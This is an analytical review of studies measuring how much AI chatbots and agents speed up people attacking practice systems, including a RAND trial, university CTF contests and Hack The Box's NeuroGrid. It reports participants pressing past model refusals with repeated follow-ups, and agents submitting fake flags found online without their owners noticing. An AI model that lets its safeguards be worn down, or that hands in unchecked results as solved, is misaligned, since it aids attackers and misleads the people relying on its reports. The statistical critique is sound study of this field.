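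Neither program contained obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling that makes some commercial software and malware hard to read. Outside the study, a tester could also have run the programs in a debugger to check an idea in minutes. Participants did not have to build an exploit. Turning a known flaw into a reliable attack may take hours more, and the study provides no data on whether AI shortens that work.

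The models used in the study became outdated quickly. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two binaries to nine models working alone as agents. Three of them, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, understood the programs about as well as the ten people with the highest comprehension rates on each binary. These three took an average of 10.5 minutes on RPC, compared with 75 for those people (7.2 times as fast), and 11.1 minutes on Secrets, compared with 46.6 (4.2 times as fast).

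Some of these models may have been trained on the programs' source code, because it was public before their training data ended. The comparison also leaves out the time a person would need to check an agent's answer, so it does not measure how much faster a human tester would become.

Even so, some reverse engineers have already changed how they work. In Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, a developer of BinSync, the software behind the study's recording system, describes a qualifying round for the DEF CON hacking contest in which nobody on the team had a decompiler open. Coding agents analysed the binaries, while the people suggested approaches, rejected exploits that did not work and improved the agents' tools.

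## The RAND trial of 157 novices and technical participants

RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation, tested AI help on complete attacks, whereas the reverse engineers in Basque and colleagues' study read code but did not have to break into anything. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND had 157 people attack practice systems, half with AI chatbots and half without. AISI commissioned the trial, and RAND published the results in May 2026.

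Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither speed-up was statistically significant, and most participants with AI still failed the harder challenges.

### Skill tiers, targets and models

AISI wanted to know how much AI helps non-expert attackers, so RAND studied people less skilled than offensive security specialists, in two tiers it calls novices and technical participants. Sperisen and colleagues report that the technical tier included some people with a cybersecurity background, so others in it presumably had none. RAND's summary of the trial does not give the dividing line between the tiers or the number of people in each. If the tiers were about equal in size, each had roughly 39 people with AI and 39 without.

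The participants faced three attack chains, which covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Each chain was a capture-the-flag challenge with questions along the way, so RAND could see how far people got even if they didn't finish. Participants had eight hours, compared with the one hour Meta's volunteers had for each machine.

Participants with AI used it as a chatbot. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The headline results combine all the models, so they can't show whether a newer model such as GPT-5 saved people more time than an older one such as Sonnet 3.7.

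Randomly assigning participants to AI removes the practice effect that made Meta's results hard to interpret. However, differences in skill between participants do not cancel out as they would in a crossover trial, where each person works both with and without AI.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define a human uplift study as one that measures AI's effect on human performance relative to a status quo. The result therefore depends on what the control group can use. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the control group in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues could use the internet, including Google and YouTube. Meta's volunteers had a search engine in both hours. RAND says only that its control groups had no access to AI. If they could search the web, the speed-up ratio measures what a chatbot adds to a search engine, which is what matters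 to a working tester. Otherwise, some of the gain came from being able to look things up.

### Speed among those who finished

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up ratio among people who finished | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Time saved | 55% | 29% |
| Narrowest possible 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 1.0 to 4.8 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Rise in completion on the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |

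RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals, so the third row shows the narrowest ones consistent with its results. At the usual 5% threshold, the interval around a non-significant ratio includes 1.0, which means no change in speed. Statisticians normally calculate these intervals on a logarithmic scale, so they extend by the same factor in both directions. An interval that reaches down from 2.2 to 1.0 therefore also reaches up by a factor of 2.2, to 4.8.

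The novices' result is therefore compatible with both no time saving and a nearly fivefold speed-up. The evidence that novices gained more speed than technical participants is even weaker. The novices' speed-up ratio was about 1.6 times as high, but even with the narrowest possible intervals, the true figure could be between 0.7 and 3.7. If the two groups gained equally, chance would still produce a gap this large at least 30% of the time.

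The summary also omits the number of finishers, which would help readers judge these ratios. Hardly anyone completed the two harder practice chains, so the ratios of 2.2 and 1.4 must be based almost entirely on people who finished the easiest one.

The ratios also compare only participants who finished, so the two groups being compared may no longer be alike. An invented example with results close to RAND's shows how much this could matter. Suppose 8 of 40 novices finish without AI, in an average of 5.5 hours, and 15 of 40 finish with AI, in an average of 2.5 hours. Completion rises by 17.5 percentage points, and the speed-up ratio among finishers is 2.2.

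If AI also prevents nobody from finishing, then eight of the 15 finishers with AI would have finished anyway, and the other seven finished only because of AI. Nobody can tell which are which. AI made the eight 3.7 times as fast if they were the fastest of the 15, averaging 1.5 hours, but only 1.6 times as fast if they were the slowest, averaging about 3.5 hours. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing who would have finished without help.

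The seven extra finishers were probably among the slower ones, since they needed help to finish. If so, 2.2 understates the speed-up for people who could have finished alone. But the chatbot could also have let some weak novices finish quickly by giving them the missing answer, which would raise the ratio. Extra finishers should distort the technical participants' ratio less, because that group's completion rate rose by only 5 points.

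Most of the novices in the example never finish, so the 2.2 also isn't the time saving for an average novice. Counting those who never finish at eight hours gives an average of 7.5 hours without AI and 5.9 with it, a ratio of about 1.3. For RAND's own data, a survival curve for each group would be more useful than either ratio.

### Completion on the easy and hard chains

On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher than without it for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. RAND calls its completion estimates "generally statistically insignificant" for both types of participant.

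With 39 novices in each group, an increase of 18 percentage points in completion means about seven more people finished. If completion rose from 20% to 38%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about a 2-point decrease to a 38-point increase. AI probably helped novices to finish, but the result could have been very different if a few people had done better or worse.

A trial of that size would also have only about a 40% chance of producing a significant result if the true completion rates were 20% and 38%. For an 80% chance, RAND would have needed about 200 novices, 100 in each group, which is more than the 157 people in the entire trial. To detect a rise of 5 points among technical participants, it would probably have needed more than 1,000 in each group.

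RAND's trial was nevertheless large for this kind of research. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of whether AI helps people with tasks relevant to biological, chemical and similar weapons. Neither a study of 30 experts nor one of 15 small teams found a significant benefit. A study of 57 novices did, because the effect was very large. On computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. If a fifth of RAND's novices could finish the easiest chain alone, the trial would easily have detected a fourfold increase. Its results are consistent with a moderate benefit but not with one of that size.

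The lack of a significant difference is much more informative on the two harder chains, which nearly everyone failed with or without AI. If none of the roughly 78 people with AI had finished a particular chain, the true completion rate for similar people would very probably be below 4%. Three successes would raise that limit only to about 10%. The chatbots of 2025 clearly did not enable ordinary technical people to carry out these attacks. RAND's researchers later solved every challenge with an AI agent in under an hour each, so the attacks were possible.

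The trial has hardly any finishing times to compare on those chains, so it can't show whether AI made people faster at hard targets. A participant might have reached the halfway point in two hours with AI or five without it, then got stuck either way. Neither the completion rate nor the speed-up ratio would include the three hours saved.

Counting completed steps uses some of this information. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, whose title refers to attackers who rely on code written by others, compared novices given AI-written code with novices given only the internet. In 101 attempts at eight tasks, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The study measured progress instead of speed, but its statistically significant result with only 38 participants shows that measuring partial progress can reveal a benefit to novices with far fewer people than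 RAND had.

The difference between the tiers is harder to interpret. RAND suggests that the larger rise among novices may be an example of "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers more, bringing them closer to stronger ones, but it describes the evidence for this as limited. With about 39 people per group, the margin of error on the 13-point difference between the tiers would be roughly 30 points.

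Technical participants may also have had less room to improve. If their completion rate rose from 85% to 90% while the novices' rose from 20% to 38%, novices would have gained more percentage points, but AI would have eliminated a third of the technical participants' failures and less than a quarter of the novices'. RAND's summary does not give the starting rates, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

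### Onboarding and execution

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this onboarding uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue with the attack. Execution uplift would be a boost across all the tasks in the chain.

The difference should be visible in how many people get past each question. The table compares three cases for a hypothetical chain of five questions. Without AI, 70% of the people who reach each question answer it. One assistant raises that rate to 95% on the first question only, and another raises it to 80% on every question.

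| Share of all participants who answer | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| AI helps only on the first question | 95% | 67% | 47% | 33% | 23% |
| AI helps on every question | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% |

An assistant that helps only at the start gives people a 25-point advantage on the first question, but this shrinks to 6 points by the last. One that helps throughout gets more people to the end of the chain, because the small advantages on each question add up, taking the gap from 10 points on the first question to 16 on the last.

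RAND's novices resembled the first case, but the same pattern could have other causes. Later questions may have been too hard for the chatbots, or so few people may have reached them that there was little to measure. The people who reached them with AI were probably also weaker on average than those who reached them without it, which can hide a real benefit.

Suppose 100 people work in each group. Without AI, 70 answer the first question and 49 of those answer the second, a rate of 70%. With AI, 95 answer the first question. AI also helps the 70 who would have got that far anyway, so 56 of them answer the second question instead of 49. Only ten of the 25 extra people answer it. The rate on the second question is then 66 out of 95, or 69%. AI seems to have made no difference on the second question, although it helped the original 70.

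It is also unclear whether novices learned the basic skills or could only perform them with the chatbot's help. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues reported a trial with 573 consultants on data science tasks outside their usual skills. Those who had ChatGPT and some training in how to use it scored higher on all three tasks. Afterwards, there was no evidence that they were better at answering technical questions without it. Wiles and colleagues compare the model to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

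If RAND's novices were in the same position, they would lose most of their advantage as soon as they lost the chatbot. RAND could have checked this by taking the chatbot away from some participants after the first few questions. A novice who had learned to use a scanning tool would continue at the same speed, while one who had copied commands without understanding them would slow down or stop.

Motivation is even harder to assess, because participants could hardly avoid knowing whether they had AI. Someone who expected to use a chatbot and was told to work without one might have given up sooner out of disappointment. That would look like a benefit of AI but would be an effect of the trial itself. Attackers outside the trial may behave differently, but RAND still advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

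Giving up early would also affect the speed results. If many people without AI gave up after an hour or two, those who finished would mostly be the most capable, and their fast times would make the measured speed-up from AI too small.

### Time lost to refusals

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests that could help an attacker. Half of the roughly 78 participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those, about 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups.

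RAND concludes that refusals made participants less efficient but does not say how many minutes they lost. The time lost directly may have been small. If each follow-up took three minutes to write and read, three follow-ups would take nine minutes. In the earlier invented example, where finishers with AI took 2.5 hours, subtracting nine minutes from each of their times would raise the speed-up ratio only from 2.2 to 2.3.

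Refusals could slow participants more when they come at a difficult point in the attack chain. A novice who doesn't know what to do next has few other options if the chatbot won't explain it, and may spend an hour on a bad idea or give up. A more experienced person can often look up the missing detail or phrase the question more precisely. Refusals could therefore have slowed novices more than technical participants, although RAND's headline figures do not separate the two groups.

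The number of follow-ups also leaves out people who avoided asking a question because they expected a refusal, and those who gave up on the chatbot after the first refusal. Still, these figures are useful because Meta's trial used an unmoderated model and could not have produced them. RAND's 2.2 and 1.4 include any time people lost to the models' safeguards, and the same models without safeguards might have saved more time.

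Authorised testers can run into the same problem. A request for help breaking into a server looks much the same whether or not the server's owner has agreed to it, and a chatbot usually cannot check. Judging by RAND's figures, such interruptions were common with 2025 models. How often professionals met them would depend on the models they used and how they described their work.

### Technical participants and professional testers

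RAND set out to study people below expert level, and nothing in its description of the technical participants suggests that they were professional penetration testers. A testing company therefore may not see the same 1.4-times speedup, which would shorten a ten-day engagement to about seven days.

A background in computing, or even in security, does not guarantee the skills needed for this work. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* describes a project that needed people who could navigate a realistic network. Its organisers screened 269 candidates, of whom 61 (23%) qualified. The researchers warn that self-reported skill can be unreliable, and they instead examined two other screening methods, the OSCP certificate and a purpose-built capture-the-flag test.

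The technical participants' results support the same conclusion, since almost none of them finished the harder chains in the time available, with or without AI. RAND did not report a comparison group of professionals, so it is unknown how quickly a good tester would have completed those chains.

Professionals might gain less than the technical participants did. They already know how to start an attack and have their own scripts and notes for routine work, so AI would help them less with both. They would also save little time on an easy target. Someone who can finish in an hour without AI saves only 17 minutes by working 1.4 times as fast, while a novice who goes from 5.5 hours to 2.5 saves three hours.

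Professionals might also gain more than RAND's participants, because they can describe the problem to the chatbot better, recognise a wrong answer sooner and act on a good one without further explanation. These advantages would matter most in the later stages of a hard attack, where RAND's participants usually got stuck. To measure how much time AI saves there, researchers would have to give attack chains as hard as RAND's to people who can finish them without AI.

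## How players gained and lost time with an assistant in a live university contest

RAND's summary gives completion rates and speeds but not how participants used their chatbots from hour to hour. Researchers from IBM and William & Mary, a university in Virginia, recorded this during a 24-hour CTF contest with 17 new challenges. Their February 2026 paper, *From assistance to autonomy*, studies 41 of the 95 contestants, using conversations logged by their AI assistant.

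Everyone in the study had access to AI, so without a comparison group it cannot show whether the assistant saved time overall, or how much. It does show what people did with the assistant and where they got stuck.

The assistant, CTFriend, was a chat website that gave players access to three of Anthropic's Claude models and a searchable collection of security documents. It logged 2,299 messages in 168 conversations with 38 players. One researcher spent more than 170 hours labelling the conversations, then relabelled 50 of them three weeks later to check for consistency. The two sets of labels mostly agreed, but another person might have labelled some conversations differently.

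### From small questions to whole challenges

Before the contest, 80% of the players expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and 61% expected to refine solutions with it step by step. In practice, players most commonly pasted in the whole challenge and asked the model to solve it. A typical player delegated 38% of their tasks in some form.

Players handed more of the work to the assistant as the contest went on. Someone who first asked which command would produce a particular output might later ask only what to try next. The researchers saw this especially in lower-scoring teams and among people with little AI experience.

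Higher-scoring teams did the opposite. They often gave the model entire challenges at the start, then broke the remaining ones into smaller pieces and became more involved themselves. This is probably efficient in a short contest, because a team quickly finds out which challenges the model can solve alone and can save its own time for the others. A team that starts with small questions may spend an hour on something the model could have done alone, then run out of ideas and hand over the hardest challenges.

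### Quick replies and repeated prompts

During the contest, players usually ran the assistant's commands straight away, although most had said they preferred to understand a command before running it. Players took a median of 23 seconds to send back the output after the assistant suggested a command or code, and they rejected fewer than 1% of such suggestions after reviewing them.

The assistant encouraged this pace by suggesting next steps unprompted 949 times. When players simply approved a suggestion or acted on it, the median delay was 14 seconds. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these players were mainly copying text between the model and the computer.

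Working this way saves time if the model is on the right track. Otherwise, 20 exchanges at 23 seconds each take nearly eight minutes, plus the model's response time, and may leave the player no closer to the flag. On harder challenges, players with little security knowledge often gave the model too little information at the start and then kept refining an approach that could not work.

Stronger players gave the assistant information it could not get by itself. One high-scoring team noticed that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, told the assistant, and included later results in its prompts. A lower-scoring team pasted in output with much less explanation. Some players who no longer understood the problem kept asking for explanations or just asked for the flag, and the assistant's suggestions became less useful.

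The weakest teams also tended to resubmit the same challenge in the hope of a better answer, which the researchers compare to playing a slot machine. Among the lowest-scoring teams with the least security knowledge, 23% of requests to solve a whole challenge were followed by another request to solve the same one. The researchers report that 13% of these repeats succeeded, compared with 27% of all tasks by people new to AI, but their appendix defines the 13% as the share that failed, so the actual success rate is unclear.

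Trying again can be worthwhile. If each attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 61% of the time. But these players usually repeated the request in the same conversation, where the model's earlier wrong answers were still part of its input, so the attempts were not independent.

Players in another university contest behaved similarly. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, used a language model to classify 48 conversations from the 2025 contests run by CSAW, a student cybersecurity event. The AI led the problem-solving in 29 of them (60%), and players iterated blindly in 26. Two people checked 15 of the classified conversations and agreed with the model's labels for 12.

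The conversations led by AI averaged only 1.8 rounds, compared with 10.3 for those in which the person and the model reasoned together. Xi and colleagues see the short conversations as a concern for education because the students did little of the thinking, but these conversations may have saved time. The researchers analysed only teams that had solved at least one challenge, so some of the conversations were probably short because the model solved an easy problem almost immediately.

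### Invented facts, faulty code and refusals

In the William & Mary contest, the labelled conversations contained 214 logic errors, 182 cases in which the model made something up, and 33 errors in the model's text or code, including code that did not do what the player had asked. One answer could contain several kinds of error. The conversations contained only 19 refusals, whereas half of RAND's participants with AI encountered at least one.

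The researchers did not measure how many minutes players lost to each error. A refusal is obvious, but an invented fact can lead someone to look for a weakness that doesn't exist, as happened to three reverse engineers in the study by Basque and colleagues. Players could also lose time by missing good answers. The assistant came close to the flag, or to correct instructions for finding it, 30 times. In four cases the player clearly did not notice, and in 21 the researchers could not tell whether the player noticed.

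Errors were more common in the conversations of players with little AI experience than in those of experienced users (42% against 17%). The less experienced players' conversations also contained 91% of the refusals. One participant asked outright for a target's social security number, and the model declined. The researchers blame some of the players' frustration on poor prompts, but less experienced players may also have asked about different things or kept going for longer after a conversation had gone wrong.

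### Skill with AI and skill in security

The highest scorers said they were skilled in both AI and security. Of the players who knew a lot about AI but little about security, 64% had intermediate or high scores, and 91% solved more than one challenge. Among players with little experience of either, 85% solved one challenge or none.

These groups were small. The figures of 64% and 91% would fit seven and ten people out of 11, or 14 and 20 out of 22. Only three players had at least intermediate security skill but little AI experience. Two of them solved at most one challenge, but three players are far too few to show that security skill is of little use without AI skill.

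Experienced AI users succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for inexperienced users. They also used recognised prompting techniques, such as working through a challenge in several logical steps, far more often. Better prompting may explain much of the difference, but people who use AI a lot may also be better programmers, and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to learn prompting.

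*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, a randomised trial of 673 German IT apprentices by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, supports the general idea. It found that access to AI generally raised scores more among apprentices whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median.

If the two skills are separate, labels such as "novice" and "expert" leave out how skilled a person is with language models. Meta, RAND, and Basque and colleagues all grouped people by their technical or security experience. A novice who used language models every day would have been grouped with one who had hardly tried them, although the two might have saved very different amounts of time.

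One player with no CTF experience used the assistant well by asking it many questions and giving it better tasks based on the answers. This player finished with the second-highest score among players at that level and said their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

### The same models without the players

The researchers also gave the 17 challenges to autonomous agents. They combined four agent systems with each of the three Claude models that players could use, for 12 entries. The best entry, a commercial agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have tied for third using the same model.

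The winning combination used $95.32 worth of model access and reached its final score after about four hours of running time, which the researchers estimate was a fifth of the human teams' cumulative runtime. Since the players had access to the same models, the researchers conclude that people were often the bottleneck because they wrote poor prompts and left out necessary context.

That is plausible, given how many players ran commands without thinking about them. If a person only copies text back and forth, an agent that runs the commands itself avoids those 23-second delays and can also work through the night.

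The comparison of times is less convincing. A team's time in a 24-hour contest includes meals, sleep and work on other challenges, while the agent's includes only the time it was running. The agent's average times for all 17 challenges also add up to nearly 15 hours, so the four-hour figure apparently leaves out most of the time it spent on challenges it never solved. A team using the agent would not know in advance which challenges to skip, although it could run the agent on several at once.

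The agents also had the advantage of up to three attempts at each challenge, and the best ones could install tools and use them directly. Removing the human was not enough to produce a good result, since agents without such flexible tools did much worse with the same model. With Sonnet 4.5, an agent built at New York University solved seven challenges, and the one supplied with the Cybench test set solved three.

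People could also help an agent that was stuck. At the researchers' request, the developers of the commercial agent returned to the five challenges it had failed and helped it solve two, which raised its score to 5,700 points and put it in first place. In one of the two, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a graphical display. A person told it to examine the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking more widely through the program. The study does not report how long this took. Because the developers already knew which challenges the agent had failed, it would have been easier for them to see where it needed help.

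Results from the CSAW contest fit this account. The 17 teams that worked by conversing with a model solved an average of 2.7 of the 16 challenges, while two teams using autonomous agents averaged 5.5 and three that combined the approaches averaged 7.7. But the groups using agents were small, and Xi and colleagues warn that those teams may have been more experienced or done more engineering work.

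More recent data suggest that contest times have fallen sharply. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of records from picoCTF, a large contest run by Carnegie Mellon University. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to five minutes in 2026. The share of participants solving hard challenges rose from 5–7% in earlier years to more than 18%.

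AI is the most likely explanation for the eightfold drop in the time to first solve, but the platform does not record who used it. That time comes from the fastest of nearly 3,000 teams, so the drop does not mean that typical players became eight times as fast. Some players had handed over so much work that they no longer checked the results. Kearns and colleagues describe agents that found fake flags online and submitted them without their owners noticing.

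### One novice with an agent

Another study from February 2026, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), does compare times, but for only one person. That person, one of the paper's two authors, was a computer science student who had about six years of experience in running and engineering computer systems but had never done a penetration test or a CTF challenge. The student used Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an agent framework that connects language models to hacking tools.

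After practising on challenges from another contest, the student attempted five from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. The researchers compared the student's times with times reported in a survey by other people who had tried the challenges.

| Challenge | Novice with CAI | Average for others | Others who tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (exploiting a program) | 7 hours | 1.8 hours | 18 |
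| Cyber-Gateway (web) | 1 hour | 0.8 hours | 7 |
| Nokia (decoding a text message) | 1 hour | 2.3 hours | 10 |
| KDF_Dream (cryptography) | 10 hours, unsolved | 3.3 hours | 4 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag (reverse engineering) | 4 hours | 7.7 hours | 4 |

The novice was slower than average on three challenges, one of which remained unsolved, and faster on two. On CorpoFeed, the framework could not use a debugger properly, so the student had to do part of the work by hand.

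The averages are unreliable. Only three people gave a time for 60-seconds-to-flag, and the published mean and spread match times of one, four and 18 hours, so the novice's four hours equal the middle result. Without the 18-hour result, the average would be 2.5 hours and the novice would be slower than average. For KDF_Dream, only one of the four other people found a solution, so the average of 3.3 hours mostly reflects how long people spent before giving up.

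This is also not a comparison between working with and without AI, because more than half of the 29 people surveyed had used AI in penetration testing, and the survey had no question about whether they had used it on these challenges. They reported their own times long afterward, when some may have forgotten the details. CAI's developer, Alias Robotics, provided early access and support.

One person's results cannot show how much was due to CAI and how much to six years in a technical job or luck with a particular puzzle. There is no record of how long the student would have taken alone. The student did say CAI made it easier to know where to start, which is similar to the early help RAND found among novices.

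CAI may have made individual attempts faster without making the whole task faster. The student averaged between 12 and 30 minutes per attempt, less than the other contestants' average on every challenge, but made more attempts on each one. CorpoFeed took the student 19 attempts, compared with an average of about four for the others. On KDF_Dream, the student tried 20 approaches in ten hours and never found the flag.

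## The Hack The Box contest between AI-assisted and human-only teams

Hack The Box, the company whose practice machines Meta used in its trial, has data on more than a thousand teams, whereas Schachner and Wachter timed a single novice. In November 2025 it ran NeuroGrid, a CTF contest in which some teams used AI agents and others used no AI. Among the top 5% of teams, those with AI solved challenges about 4.1 times as fast as those without it, but across all teams they were only 1.4 times as fast.

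This pattern could appear even if AI helped experts and beginners equally. AI affects how high a team ranks, so the top AI teams are partly those for which it happened to work best. The pattern is therefore not strong evidence that experts gain the most speed from AI, and in RAND's trial novices had the larger speed-up.

### The two groups of teams

Teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges covering nine areas of security at four levels of difficulty. According to Hack The Box, 958 of the 1,337 registered human-only teams and 120 of the 156 registered AI teams attempted at least one challenge. People supervised the AI agents, which connected to the contest through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to operate other software.

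Teams in NeuroGrid chose which group to join, although Hack The Box calls it a controlled comparison. Contestants describe two separate events with the same challenges: a four-day contest for humans only (diemoeve, *Neurogrid CTF*) and one for AI agents, with AI credits worth $50,000 for the top three teams (0ca, 2025, *Neurogrid CTF*).

A "team" could be one person, such as diemoeve, who finished in the top four of the human-only contest. Hack The Box does not report team sizes, so readers can't convert its solve times into hours of human work.

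The AI teams also differed in how they used AI. 0ca, who finished fifth among them, captured 38 of the 45 flags (some challenges had more than one). 0ca mostly launched agents, watched for them to stop, and prompted them to try something else if they had stopped without solving the challenge, but worked more interactively with a model on five challenges. NeuroGrid therefore mainly compares people supervising agents with people working unaided, and provides little evidence about chatbots of the kind that RAND's participants used.

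Hack The Box sells security training and has more than 800 business customers. In its report on the contest, the company advises heads of security to train their staff in both security and the use of AI. It has a commercial interest in that advice, and the report includes no confidence intervals or individual solve times that would let readers check the figures.

### Faster at the top, but with a smaller lead in solves

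| Teams compared | Speed-up ratio | Time saved | Solve-rate ratio, AI to human-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.43 | 30% | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | 1.4 to 1.7 | 29% to 41% | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.86 | 65% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 4.12 | 76% | 1.69 |

Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster overall, 186% faster in the top 10% and 312% faster in the top 5%. It based these figures on the median time among teams that solved each challenge, so they share the weakness of any comparison that leaves out those who didn't finish.

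They also leave out the three of the 36 challenges that no AI team solved, since there are no AI times for them. The top human team solved all three. One involved a blockchain, and the other two involved exploiting a flaw in a program. 0ca thinks agents struggle with this kind of program exploitation because the debugger's lengthy output fills the model's working memory.

The solve-rate ratio for a challenge is the share of AI teams that solved it divided by the share of human-only teams that did. Hack The Box averaged this ratio across challenges, so hard challenges can have a large effect on the result. Suppose 60% of AI teams and 50% of human-only teams solve an easy challenge, while 5% and 1% solve a hard one. The ratios are 1.2 and 5, which average 3.1, but AI teams solve only 1.27 times as many challenges per team.

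The AI-assisted teams' lead in solves was largest in the middle of the difficulty range, with a ratio of 2.40 on very easy challenges, 3.89 on medium ones and 2.97 on hard ones. The ratio also varied by subject, from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding, where players repair flawed programs.

The advantage of AI-assisted teams narrows among the top teams partly because there were only 36 challenges. If a human-only team solves 30, an AI-assisted team can solve at most 1.2 times as many. The best human-only team solved all 36, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Solve rates therefore can't show whether the strongest teams benefited less from AI or had just run out of challenges, so it helps to compare speed as well.

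### The claim that weaker AI teams were slower

News coverage of NeuroGrid often also reported that weaker teams were 12.5% slower with AI. The figure appears in Hack The Box's March 2026 press release, where the company attributed the slowdown to "lower-performing" AI teams that got stuck in unproductive loops. The company's longer report does not contain the figure, and in the press release the company did not explain which teams the figure covers or how it was calculated.

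The description of the slower teams changed as others repeated it. TechIntelPro's *Hack The Box* (2026) called them "less experienced", and IT Brief New Zealand published *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) the next day. A team can perform badly with an agent for many reasons besides inexperience, such as a cheap model, a software fault or a late start.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports a slowdown for a different group. It states that AI teams were "marginally slower on average" among all teams that solved something, while Hack The Box's report states that AI teams in that same group were 43% faster.

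Both statements could be true if one uses the mean and the other the median. Suppose three AI teams solve a challenge in 2, 4 and 30 hours, and three human-only teams solve it in 6, 8 and 10. The AI teams are twice as fast by the median (4 hours against 8) but take 50% longer by the mean (12 hours against 8). A few agents stuck in loops, or a few teams that started late, would have this effect. The press release may also have taken a figure for all teams and assigned it to the wrong group. Either way, the 12.5% figure is poor evidence that AI slows beginners down.

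### Why the same ratio appears twice

Hack The Box also reports that AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams solved 16%, which it describes as a 70% higher solve rate. Dividing 27 by 16 gives 1.69, the same ratio it reports for the top 5%.

Hack The Box describes the teams behind the 27% and 16% figures in three ways. The report's cover refers to teams that completed one challenge, while the summary refers only to AI-augmented and human-only teams. The company's press release attributes the 16% to "top human-only teams".

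The press release is almost certainly wrong. The winning AI team captured 41 of the 45 flags and 0ca captured 38. If the top 5% means the best six of the 120 AI teams, their average would be at least 29% even if the other four had solved nothing. The best human-only teams must also have solved far more than 16% of the challenges, which is fewer than six.

The description on the cover fits much better. Of the 120 active AI teams, 87 completed at least one challenge (72.5%, though Hack The Box gives 73.3%). Of the 958 human-only teams, 441 (46%) did. If the teams that completed at least one challenge solved on average 27% of the challenges with AI and 16% without it, the averages for all active teams would be about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7. That is reasonably close to the reported 3.2, given that Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged them.

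The matching 1.69 for the top 5% may still be a coincidence. The company rounded the percentages, so the true ratio behind 27 and 16 could be anywhere from about 1.61 to 1.77, which makes a match less surprising. The steady decline from 3.2 to 2.84, 2.3 and 1.69 also suggests that the company calculated the last figure the same way as the others. If somebody instead copied it from the wrong group, AI's real lead in solves among the top teams is unknown.

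The 27% and 16% figures leave out teams that solved nothing, which cuts AI's lead from a ratio of roughly 2.7 to 1.7. Much of the headline advantage comes from the 517 human-only teams that tried at least one challenge and never solved any. Some of them may have spent three days on the contest, while others may have stopped after looking at one challenge. Hack The Box interprets the large overall ratio as a sign that AI helps juniors solve more than they could alone, but it could equally mean that more casual players entered the human-only contest.

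### Ranking teams by a result that AI affects

Hack The Box uses rank as a stand-in for career stage, describing the top 25% of teams as mid-career and the top 5% as elite. Its "early career" figures cover all teams, including the elite ones. The report has no data on participants' jobs or experience, so the claim that AI speeds up experts most depends on the assumption that higher-ranked teams are more expert.

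That assumption is reasonable for the human-only teams. For the AI teams, rank depends on the people's skill, the agent's quality and how well the two worked together. Selecting the top AI teams therefore also selects the teams that gained the most from AI.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose all the teams in a contest are equally skilled and would take ten hours to solve a typical challenge without AI. Of every ten teams with agents, one takes 2.5 hours because its agent suits the challenges very well, five take seven hours, and four still take ten. The median AI team takes seven hours, a speed-up ratio of 1.4. Faster teams rank higher, so the top 10% of AI teams are the ones that took 2.5 hours, and their ratio is 4. These ratios are close to NeuroGrid's, even though all the teams in the example are equally skilled.

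Agents in the real contest differed even more. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning AI entry, which used CAI, the same framework as the student in Schachner and Wachter's study. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and sells access to the model behind it. CAI scored 10,517 points in 64 minutes, while 0ca, in fifth place, needed more than 24 hours to score as many.

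The gap between those two entries had a lot to do with money and planning. To avoid wasting money, 0ca first ran a free model on all 36 challenges. It solved eight, and 0ca then moved to stronger models. A coding agent that 0ca didn't try until the last day solved two hard and two medium challenges. In hindsight, 0ca would have run several agents on every challenge from the start, a lesson someone could learn without getting better at hacking.

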